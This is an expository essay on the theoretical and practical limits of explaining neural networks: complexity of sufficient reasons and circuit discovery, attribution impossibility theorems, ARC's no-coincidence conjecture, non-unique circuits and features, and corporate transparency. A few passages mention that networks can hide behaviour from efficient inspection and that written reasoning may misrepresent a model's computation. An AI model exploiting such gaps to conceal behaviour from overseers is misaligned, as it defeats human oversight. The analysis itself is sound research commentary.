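The regulator's last question about the refused loan is harder still: what is the smallest set of entries that guarantees a refusal? A set of input values is a sufficient reason for an output if the network gives that output whatever the other inputs are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if dropping any one of its values would break the guarantee.

Consider a network that takes three votes, each 0 or 1, and outputs the majority. If s is the sum of the votes, two neurons are enough, one computing s − 1 and the other s − 2, with negative totals turned into 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0, 0, 1 and 1 for sums of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the votes are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1:

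- If the first two votes stay fixed, s is 2 or 3 and the output is always 1, so they are a sufficient reason.
- If only the first vote stays fixed, s can be 1, which gives 0. The same is true of the second vote alone.
- Adding the third vote to either of them doesn't help, because a vote of 0 can't guarantee a majority of 1s.

The first two votes are therefore the only minimal sufficient reason. If all three votes were 1, any two of them would be a minimal sufficient reason, so there can be more than one. A minimal reason is also not always the smallest. Suppose a different network outputs 1 if the first input is 1 or if the second and third both are. When all three are 1, the second and third together form a minimal reason, but the first alone is a smaller one.

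*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) compares how hard such questions are for different kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. A perceptron is a single neuron that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold.

| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that changes the output? | Efficient method | Efficient method | NP-complete |
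| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Efficient method | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give an output of 1? | #P-complete | Efficient method | #P-complete |

The hardness results for the first two questions concern their yes-or-no versions, such as whether a sufficient reason with at most five values exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and probably harder. Even a computer that could answer any NP question instantly would, as far as anyone knows, still need a long search to solve them. #P-complete problems are the hardest counting versions of NP problems.

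A perceptron is easy to analyse because its inputs contribute separately. To test whether some entries guarantee a refusal, an analyst sets every other entry to the value that most favours approval, which depends only on the sign of its weight, and adds up the weighted entries once. In the staircase network, the lamp is off when switches A and B are both up or both down, so the effect of moving one switch depends on the position of the other. With many layers and inputs, the analyst may have to try a huge number of combinations.

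*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) uses the same general approach, in which a model counts as interpretable if a computer can find an explanation efficiently. The table shows why this definition is incomplete. Decision trees are among the most transparent models, yet finding their smallest sufficient reasons is NP-hard. That problem is easier for perceptrons, but counting is harder. The results measure how hard it is to compute answers to particular questions about a model, and a model can be easy to read even when one of those answers is hard to compute.

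Finding a minimal sufficient reason, one from which no entry can be dropped, is easier than finding the smallest. For the loan form with 40 entries, it takes only 40 tests. An analyst starts with all the entries and drops each one in turn, restoring it if the rest no longer guarantee a refusal. Each test is still a hard verification problem for a multilayer network, because the analyst must determine whether any way of filling in the dropped entries leads to approval.

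### Searching for a circuit

Circuit discovery has a similar problem inside the network. Each component can be in the circuit or not, so the number of candidate circuits doubles with each added component. The last column assumes a billion tests per second.

| Components | Candidate circuits | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | About a millionth of a second |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | About a second |
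| 50 | About 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

A search can be easy even when the number of candidates is huge. There are about 10^158 ways to order 100 names, but a computer can sort them alphabetically in an instant without checking each one. Showing that no such shortcut exists for circuits requires a proof.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) gave such proofs in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, assuming P ≠ NP or similar conjectures. They studied layered networks of ordinary neurons, without attention, and considered problems such as finding the smallest set of neurons that reproduces an output without the rest. Many versions of these problems are NP-hard or worse. Several remain hard when features such as circuit size are small, and also when an approximate answer is enough. Transformers contain layers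 of ordinary neurons, so there is little reason to expect them to be easier to analyze in general.

The same paper proved that some less demanding problems can be solved efficiently. One is to find a working circuit that contains at least one component it can't do without. Researchers can do this by removing components one at a time until the behaviour disappears, then putting the last one back. With 100 components this takes at most 100 tests, but the resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary components. The circuits researchers have found in real models come from similar practical shortcuts, which don't guarantee the smallest circuit.

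### What scores for inputs can't guarantee

Another common kind of explanation, feature attribution, gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. Popular methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are "complete", meaning the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. They are also "linear", so if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

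Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these properties severely limit what one can learn from the scores. If the class of possible models is rich enough, it contains a model for every combination of a score an input might receive and a way the output might respond to small changes in that input. So for some questions about the effect of a small change, someone who sees only the score can't do better than random guessing.

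For example, the one-input models f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x² both output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an actual input of 1, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. If the input rises to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1, while the second's falls to 0.88. So a loan applicant who learns that income contributed a point towards approval can't tell whether a slightly higher income would help.

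More computing power doesn't help, because the score leaves out the necessary information. But anyone with access to the model can simply run it at 1.1 and see the output. The theorem limits one type of summary and doesn't show that the model itself is inscrutable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result about rankings of inputs. Suppose two inputs carry almost the same information, such as a person's height in centimetres and in inches. Equally accurate models may rely on either one, so any single ranking that puts one input above the other for all these models must be wrong about some of them. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know which inputs matter in the world, but less so for someone explaining a single trained network, who can report which input that network uses.

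### From hard questions to inscrutable networks

None of these theorems shows that any particular network is impossible to explain. An NP-hardness result covers an unlimited family of cases and, unless P = NP, rules out an efficient method that gets all of them right. A method may still handle most of them, or all the ones that people care about. The general travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, for example, but in May 2004 researchers proved that a tour of Sweden found 14 months earlier was the shortest possible, using the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues more broadly that advances in computing have already brought most of the good consequences of P = NP while codes remain unbroken.

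Katz and colleagues proved that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, but in the same paper they used their tool to prove several properties of early prototypes of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the system had 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each neuron can be on or off, which makes about 2 × 10^90 combinations per network, but the tool can often use the limits on the inputs to determine that a neuron is always on or always off.

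The staircase network shows how this saves work. If both switches are at least halfway up, neither A + B − 1 nor A + B can be negative. The network therefore has no negative totals to turn into 0, and it reduces to 2 − A − B. Its output must lie between 0 and 1, and there is no need to consider separate cases.

This success doesn't extend easily to language models. Kimi K3 has about 850,000 times as many neurons as one of the aircraft networks. The question must also be stated as limits on numbers, which engineers can do for a left turn but nobody knows how to do for a manipulative reply. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the idea of provable guarantees to automated circuit discovery, where researchers can at least state exactly which behaviour a circuit should reproduce.

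The theorems also mostly concern exact answers, and an approximate one is sometimes easy to get. To find out whether three entries on the loan form usually lead to a refusal, an analyst can fill in the others at random 10,000 times. The percentage of refusals in this sample will normally be within one point of the true figure. But the sample will probably miss an exception that occurs once in a billion forms, and in safety work the rare exceptions may be what matters. Barceló and colleagues found that for multilayer networks, unlike perceptrons, no efficient method can reliably estimate the number of exceptions to within a given percentage of its true value, under standard assumptions, since that would require distinguishing no exceptions from one.

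The hardness proofs also allow any weights, including those of a network that someone built to encode a logic puzzle. Gradient descent may produce networks that are much easier to understand. The network that learned to add using angles was easy to understand once researchers found the five frequencies. But ARC's 432-parameter network also came from ordinary training and still has no full explanation, so training does not guarantee simplicity. Cryptographic assumptions imply that some networks can hold behaviour that no efficient inspection would find, but like the hardness proofs, this result does not show that training usually produces such networks.

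The theorems show that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest circuit or the smallest sufficient reason for every network.

### Whether new mathematics changes the limits

AI systems have recently solved several old problems in the theory of computation, so it is worth checking whether these limits still hold. The most relevant result concerns 3-SAT. Until October 2026, many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that any method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs time that grows at least like 2^(εn), for some constant ε > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic then disproved it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new methods take about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, ignoring constant factors in the exponent.

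That exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. The running time is still far greater than any fixed power of n, so the methods do not solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Brunner and colleagues also show that many results based on the old hypothesis still hold under an older, weaker one, with slightly smaller exponents. The proofs about verification and sufficient reasons do not depend on the disproved hypothesis.

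The new 3-SAT methods can't be used to explain a network faster either. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, a formula with as many clauses as variables would need about 2^420 clauses, or 10^126, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

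Other results are related to the question but don't settle it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* lists the Unique Games Conjecture among the problems OpenAI solved in October. That proof concerns the limits of efficient methods for NP-hard problems, especially how well they can approximate answers, and applying it to explanations would take a further argument. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved that VP ≠ VNP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes this as an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, about whether certain long sums of products have shortcuts, and notes that P versus NP itself remains open. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

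A proof that P ≠ NP would make the conditional results unconditional, but they would still be about the worst case. A proof that P = NP would change more, because efficient methods would then exist for verification and for finding the smallest sufficient reason. However, a method with a running time of n^100 still counts as efficient, and it would take 10^300 steps on an input of length 1,000. Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) makes the same point about encryption, quoting a cryptographer who says that codes would become breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

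### The no-coincidence conjecture

Worst-case theorems can't be used to determine whether trained networks have explanations, but a different kind of mathematics might help. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one. A trained network's low loss is similarly surprising, since a network with random weights would do far worse.

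ARC turned this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are built from simple logical operations that can each be undone. These are different from the circuits that researchers look for inside networks. Each circuit in the conjecture turns one string of 3n bits into another. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, there are 2^20 such inputs. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 should do so. The chance that none would is about 10^−445.

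Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason of some sort. More exactly, it holds that there is an efficient checking program with two features:

- For every circuit with the property, there is a reasonably short piece of advice, its length at most a fixed power of the circuit's size, that makes the program accept.
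- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

The program may wrongly accept some circuits, so the advice is more like a strong argument than a proof. If the conjecture is true, good advice exists and a computer can check it. But finding that advice could still take an impossibly long search, which would limit how much the conjecture helps an investigator.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, moved the question closer to real networks. They replaced the reversible circuits with very wide neural networks with random weights, and the coincidence with the property that no input from a chosen set makes all the outputs negative. For this to be a real coincidence, the outputs for different inputs must be nearly independent. They showed that this requires a nonlinear activation function that averages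 0 when its input follows a standard normal distribution. ReLU averages about 0.4, and the outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer, but subtracting that average from every activation fixes this.

This improves the question but does not yet answer it. Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, whereas if it is false, that would suggest that inscrutable circuits can be common. Either way, the result might not carry over from random networks to trained ones. A 2025 Alignment Forum post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that, with an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. This makes the conjecture more important to settle, but no more likely to be true.

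The conjecture may stay open for a long time, because a refutation would also settle P versus NP. Suppose that NP = coNP, meaning that whenever a question in NP has the answer "no", there is a short, checkable proof of that as well. Every circuit with ARC's property would then have a short proof of it, and the checking program could require that proof. Far fewer than 1% of random circuits have the property, so the conjecture would be true. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, which implies that P ≠ NP. ARC also suspects that if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because they can't rule out a circuit that has the property by chance.

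ARC is going ahead without a proof. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the research programme as two bets. The first, which the director considers very likely to be right, is that all computational phenomena, including the behaviour of large models, have good explanations. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If gradient descent can produce a behaviour, perhaps it can also find the explanation. The director puts the chance that the second bet is right at less than 50%.

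The main argument for both bets is that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind. That record may be biased, since people tend to work on problems that look solvable and to remember the ones they solved. The record also consists mostly of explanations short enough for a person to discover and follow. ARC doesn't require this of its own explanations, because it wants to use them to estimate how often a model will fail or to detect unusual behaviour, and a computer could do both with an explanation no human can read.

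## When a faithful explanation is too long or not unique

An investigator with unlimited computing power could finish any search for an explanation of a network. But the shortest faithful explanation might still be too long for a person to understand, and several conflicting explanations might fit the network equally well.

### Counting descriptions

A lamp with two switches has four possible settings, so four bits, one per setting, can specify when the lamp is on. That gives 16 rules. There are only seven descriptions of two bits or fewer: the empty one, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each can describe at most one rule, so at least nine of the 16 rules need three bits or more in any code.

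With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings and 2^1,048,576 possible rules. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) shows that at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have descriptions of k bits or fewer. Fewer than one rule in 1,000 therefore has a description at least 11 bits shorter than the full list of outputs. A typical rule takes about a million bits to describe, and more computing time cannot shorten that description.

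Parity is one of the rare exceptions. The rule "the lamp shines when an odd number of switches are up" covers all 1,048,576 settings of 20 switches. With two switches, this is how a staircase light works.

Changing the language doesn't remove the need for a long explanation. People could give a complicated rule a short name, but they would still have to define the name. A rule's shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

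Trained networks are not typical functions, because training favours rules that also work on new examples, and a typical function has no pattern that carries over from one input to the next. The counting argument matters most for anything a network has learned that lacks such a pattern.

### Facts that no summary can shorten

For example, Li (2026) points out in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that nobody can derive the year a university opened from other knowledge. A reader can guess that the year lies between 1500 and 2025, but picking out the right one still takes about 9 bits of information.

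In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model can store by measuring memorization with generalization eliminated. GPT-style models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. A one-billion-parameter model could therefore hold about 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, of content that no summary could shorten without losing some of it. That is about as much as the plain text of 900 books of 500,000 characters each.

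This figure is a capacity, and a real model uses part of it for grammar and reasoning. Li also cites a lower estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which would give 250 megabytes. But even if arbitrary facts took up only a tenth of the higher figure, a complete account of them would fill 90 books.

Memorised facts rule out a short explanation that predicts every answer a model gives, but not a short explanation of how the model looks facts up. Such an explanation could leave the facts themselves in the weights. A telephone directory is just as hard to shorten, but people can easily understand how it is organised.

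Li's comparison of models suggests that skills can be compressed more than facts, so a model's skills may not consist of millions of unrelated special cases. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard tests. If factual knowledge had become more compact at the same rate, accuracy on Li's questions about obscure facts would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models, it rose by about 0.1 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models therefore used many more parameters than those skills required, although 7 billion is still far too many for a person to read.

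### Brevity against faithfulness

Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*. A one-page summary has to leave things out, and a shorter one leaves out more. Researchers can remove 19 of every 20 parameters from some networks with little loss of performance, but a network of a million parameters would still have 50,000 left. Heat maps that give each part of the input a single score are much shorter but often unreliable.

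Søgaard proposes to choose the explanation that minimises a weighted sum of its size and its disagreement with the network. Suppose the bank's analysts have three explanations of their lending network, and add a penalty for each rule to the number of wrong predictions per 100 decisions:

| Explanation | Wrong per 100 | Total at 0.00001 per rule | Total at 0.001 per rule | Total at 0.1 per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
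| 3 rules | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | **8.3** |
| 300 rules | 1 | 1.0 | **1.3** | 31 |
| 40,000 rules | 0 | **0.4** | 40 | 4,000 |

Each explanation scores best under one of the penalties. The bank can't work out which penalty to use from the mathematics alone, because the choice depends on who will read the explanation and how much harm a wrong prediction would do.

Rao's version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. An explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must disagree with the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model's function, so the model's complexity could not be higher than the explanation's.

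This is nearly true by definition, and it is weaker than it sounds because the disagreement may concern only one input in a billion. The limit also depends on the length of the shortest program, not the size of the network. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied has about 227,000 parameters, but "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" gives nearly all of its answers. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers often can't tell how short the shortest explanation is.

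Rao's explanations also need only match a model's outputs, so one explanation would fit both staircase networks when every switch is fully up or down. An explanation of the mechanism may have to be longer.

For almost all functions of 20 inputs, Rao's proof establishes that any description of up to about 189,000 bits, or 18% of the full list of outputs, gets at least a quarter of the outputs wrong. Rao states that this holds for any description noticeably shorter than the full list, which is too strong. A description that lists three-quarters of the outputs and guesses 0 for the rest would usually get only about an eighth wrong.

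Rao concludes that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. This is right if the explanation must cover everything a model does, but many questions are narrower. Rao also shows that an explanation of a model's behaviour in one region can be much simpler than a complete one. If 10 of the 20 switches stay fixed, a full description of even a typical rule has to cover only 1,024 settings. An applicant who wants to know why a loan was refused needs only a local explanation like this.

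### Whether a long explanation gives anyone understanding

Even if the 40,000 rules are the shortest exact account of the bank's network, an official can still search them. Searching for "postcode" finds every rule that mentions it, but misses rules that use another proxy for ethnicity nobody thought to look for.

The analysts could also arrange the rules in layers, with 40 chapters and a one-sentence summary of each. If each summary is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 40 are right at once only 67% of the time. Layers therefore work best when each decision depends on only a few chapters, or when the summaries include their exceptions.

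If an AI system reads the rules for the official and reports that rule 31,207 uses postcodes, the official can check that rule. If it reports that no rule uses postcodes, the official would have to run a simple program over the whole list to check.

It seems reasonable to say that people understand a system to the extent that they can answer new questions about it, including what would happen if it changed. By that standard, an official with a good index and reliable summaries can understand much of the lending policy. An official who can only repeat the AI's answers doesn't understand the policy, even if the AI does.

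### Several circuits for one network

Suppose the staircase network has a spare neuron R, identical to Q, and its output is P − 2Q − 2R, with anything below 0.5 counted as "off". With both switches up, the output is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. Removing either Q or R raises it to 0, so the lamp stays off in all three cases. P and Q together reproduce the lamp's behavior perfectly, but so do P and R, so matching that behavior doesn't determine which pair is the circuit.

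Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem on a much larger scale. They trained a network on the staircase rule, which logicians call "exclusive or". The network had only two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output, so they could run every possible sub-network separately. Of these, 85 gave perfect answers.

The researchers then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits with a logical operation, such as "both" or "at least one", that fitted its activations and the labels of the neurons before it. Each circuit allowed an average of 536 sets of labels, for about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two algorithms for the rule and looked for neurons that carried out their steps. Neurons counted as a match only if swapping their activations between inputs changed the output exactly as the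 algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As layer size increased from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several operations at once, which gives some hope for models that use the same neurons for many tasks. However, part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

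*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more than one faithful explanation of a language model's behaviour. The number of possible sub-networks grows so quickly that many must produce nearly the same result, and small differences don't change the model's answer. The paper proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same behaviour.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. The models answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but preferred "Simba" when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about the film's main character. Replacing activations this way changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across the three models. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in each case and found that in 17 cases,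 two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but only 4 of the other 13, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

Different circuits can be parts of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five language models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

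Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much worse disagreement about how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven of the analyst's choices, using only options from published software, and 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement of where in the model the work happens and how many parts it involves. The most common statement placed the work in early layers, and the next most common in late ones. Overall, 73% of pairs gave different statements, so two auditors who filed them would usually contradict each other. The circuits also agreed in function barely more than chance would predict, so they were not interchangeable. The study covers only one model and one task.

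### Features that depend on the starting values

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched each feature with its best counterpart in the other autoencoder and counted it as shared if the two features' encoder directions were within about 45 degrees of each other and their decoder directions were too.

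Autoencoders trained in separate runs on the same model shared only 42% of their features when the model had 160 million parameters, and 30% when larger autoencoders were trained on Llama 3 8B. In nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good descriptions, so any single run misses features that a person could have understood. Older types of autoencoder were more consistent between runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

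Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, by a slightly looser test. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations. The unstable features differed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Similarly, a map of a field with axes pointing north and east shares no axis with one whose axes point north-east and north-west, but either can be used to locate every point in the field.

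There may even be a single correct list of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that there is one under strong assumptions: each activation is an exact sum of a few features, the features' directions are distinct enough, and the inputs combine the features in varied enough ways. Any shorter list must then use at least twice as many features to describe some inputs. The theory also predicts that autoencoders find the most common features first and keep them as the autoencoders get larger. In two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 features had matches in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features.

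These figures support a common core of features, but not yet a single true list to which every feature belongs. The remaining 30% could be either true features that the larger autoencoders missed, or by-products of the method.

### Whether there is a fact of the matter

There is clearly a fact about how the network with the spare neuron works. Q and R each subtract enough to turn the lamp off. Someone who names P and Q as the whole mechanism will wrongly expect the lamp to fail when Q is removed. Both small circuits fail a test that requires an explanation to predict the effect of every such removal, while the full account passes.

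Much of the disagreement that Méloux and colleagues found comes from weak criteria of this kind. They judged a circuit by how it performed alone, so it could pass even if the full network also did something else. They also allowed only yes-or-no labels for its neurons, which ruled out labels such as "counts the raised switches". They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out.

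But stricter criteria make explanations longer. The full list of weights predicts the result of every possible intervention, but it is what people wanted explained. A shorter account has to leave something out, and people can reasonably leave out different things. There may therefore be no single short explanation of a large model that is correct for every purpose.

When several explanations fit the same network, some may still be better than others. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that use different basic quantities and make the same predictions. Two sets of axes for the same activations differ in a similarly harmless way. But an engineer who thinks early layers produce a behavior may change a different part of the model than one who thinks late layers do, and an experiment can show which change has the intended effect.

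### The pessimists and a reply

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in October 2024 that for fundamental reasons he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, although some interesting clues were possible. The Spanish technology site Xataka, which quotes the remark, doesn't report the reasons, but they could plausibly include the length and non-uniqueness of faithful explanations. Bengio hoped that the process by which an AI reaches its answers could be made to break down into interpretable parts, so that people wouldn't have to decode the whole network.

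Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, has a different worry, quoted in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that perhaps "a large fraction of the neural network universe is effectively unobservable dark matter". This could happen if many features are extremely rare. If a feature occurs once in a billion tokens, researchers would have to process about 100 billion tokens to see it 100 times. That would be a practical limit on computation, however, and the results of Peng and colleagues suggest that larger autoencoders can keep finding rarer features without losing the common ones.

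In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the claim that good models must be uninterpretable, or that their faithful explanations must become uselessly complex. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on understanding those. Potts accepts that current methods may fail and treats this as a reason to look for better ones.

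This is a good argument against giving up, but access to every number doesn't make the shortest explanation any shorter. Biologists also succeed largely by explaining one organ or process at a time. Evidence is mixed on whether a model's quality conflicts with its interpretability. OpenAI's sparse models became easier to read but less capable, whereas Cammarata's improvements to InceptionV1's architecture made its last layer much more readable. The conflict is therefore not general, even if it is real for some designs.

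### Concepts that people lack

A network may also group things in ways that people don't. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, ceramic tiles and insulin. These seem unrelated until someone notices that all of them are made in Italy. People already have that concept, even if it didn't occur to them here. A concept with no short description in any human language would be more troubling.

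Researchers could handle one such concept by defining it at length, giving it a name and then using the name, as physicists did with entropy. But if a network used millions of these concepts, the list of definitions would itself be too long to learn.

Peng and colleagues give a reason to expect considerable overlap. Someone who had only seen trees beside pavements might invent one word for the pair, but would then need an awkward phrase for a tree on its own. Separate words are more efficient once situations vary enough, which may be why nearly all languages have words for "river", "red" and "drink". The argument is weaker for a network trained on something people don't perceive, such as radio signals.

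To show that a network uses a concept people lack, researchers would need several kinds of evidence. The feature representing the concept should reappear in independently trained networks, and changing it should alter the output in a consistent way. It should also work on new inputs, because otherwise it may just be a memorised list. People and AI systems should be unable to describe the feature well enough to predict when it is active, even after studying many examples. People who can learn to recognise it from examples but can't define it have acquired the concept without having a word for it.

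Existing studies provide little sign that networks often use concepts people lack. If they did, many features should recur reliably across training runs and still be hard to describe. But Paulo and Belrose found that features that recur in more runs have better descriptions on average, and Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfectly scored descriptions among stable features as among unstable ones. These scores cover only features that autoencoders find, and they are averages, which could hide a few exceptions. The best place to look for exceptions is among features that recur in nearly every run, strongly affect the output and still have poor descriptions.

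## Opacity that developers choose

Even developers don't know why a large model gives the answers it does. But outsiders also don't know many things that a developer keeps private, or would know if it had built a simpler system. People say "black box" in all these cases. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, point out that people use the metaphor both to claim that they don't know how an algorithm works and to complain that its opacity blocks public scrutiny. The two are easy to confuse, so a firm with a secret points table can avoid questions about it by relying on the general belief that nobody can explain AI.

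### What developers know and do not publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project led by university researchers, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Its third edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, covers the leading model of each of 13 companies. Some of the counts are:

| Information | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
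|---|---|
| Model weights | 5 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Main sources of licensed training data | 1 |
| Computing power used for the final training run | 2 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

Most of these are cases of secrecy, since a company can hardly train a model without knowing roughly how much data it used or what it paid. It is less clear whether a company is being secretive when it doesn't report the overlap between its training data and tests. This overlap matters because a model that has seen the questions in training may score well from memory. A company that has never measured it has nothing to disclose, but not measuring it would still be partly a choice, because only the company has both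 sets of data.

Some developers also withhold the full text of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek showed the full reasoning of its R1 model and published the weights. The written reasoning may already misrepresent what the model computed, and a summary may then misrepresent the reasoning.

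The average score on the index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in 2025. The fall in the average is at best a rough guide to how much transparency changed. Wan and colleagues replaced or rewrote all but nine of the questions and made several stricter. They also added companies, including the first Chinese ones. Only seven companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, which probably lowered the scores because companies can publish new information in these reports.

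A company that stops disclosing information it used to disclose is better evidence of a real decline. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training. It disclosed none of these in 2025, although its overall score was far higher than in 2023.

### The reasons for withholding it

Companies usually defend secrecy by citing competition, security or privacy. Competition is the most general reason. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies prefer not to describe their computing infrastructure because they see it as an advantage over rivals. They also point to lawsuits, which companies have less cause to mention as a reason. Copyright holders are suing several developers over their training data. Publishing the results of risk tests could likewise help people who sue over harm. This may be why 12 of the 13 companies published tests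 of their models' capabilities but only four published tests of the models' risks.

Security is a good reason to keep some things private, such as a model's weights, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The argument is weaker for general descriptions. Anthropic and Google cited security when they declined to answer some of the index's questions, yet both described how they protect their weights from theft, which one might expect to be the most sensitive subject.

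Privacy is a reason for a company not to publish the user conversations it has trained on, but the company can still state that it uses them, which products they come from and how it informs users of this.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. It published the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model, about $10 million, of which $4 million went on data processing and $2 million on the final training run. So a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything the index covers. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value disclosure more than consumers do, and its model is small, so it had less to lose by disclosing than a company developing frontier models.

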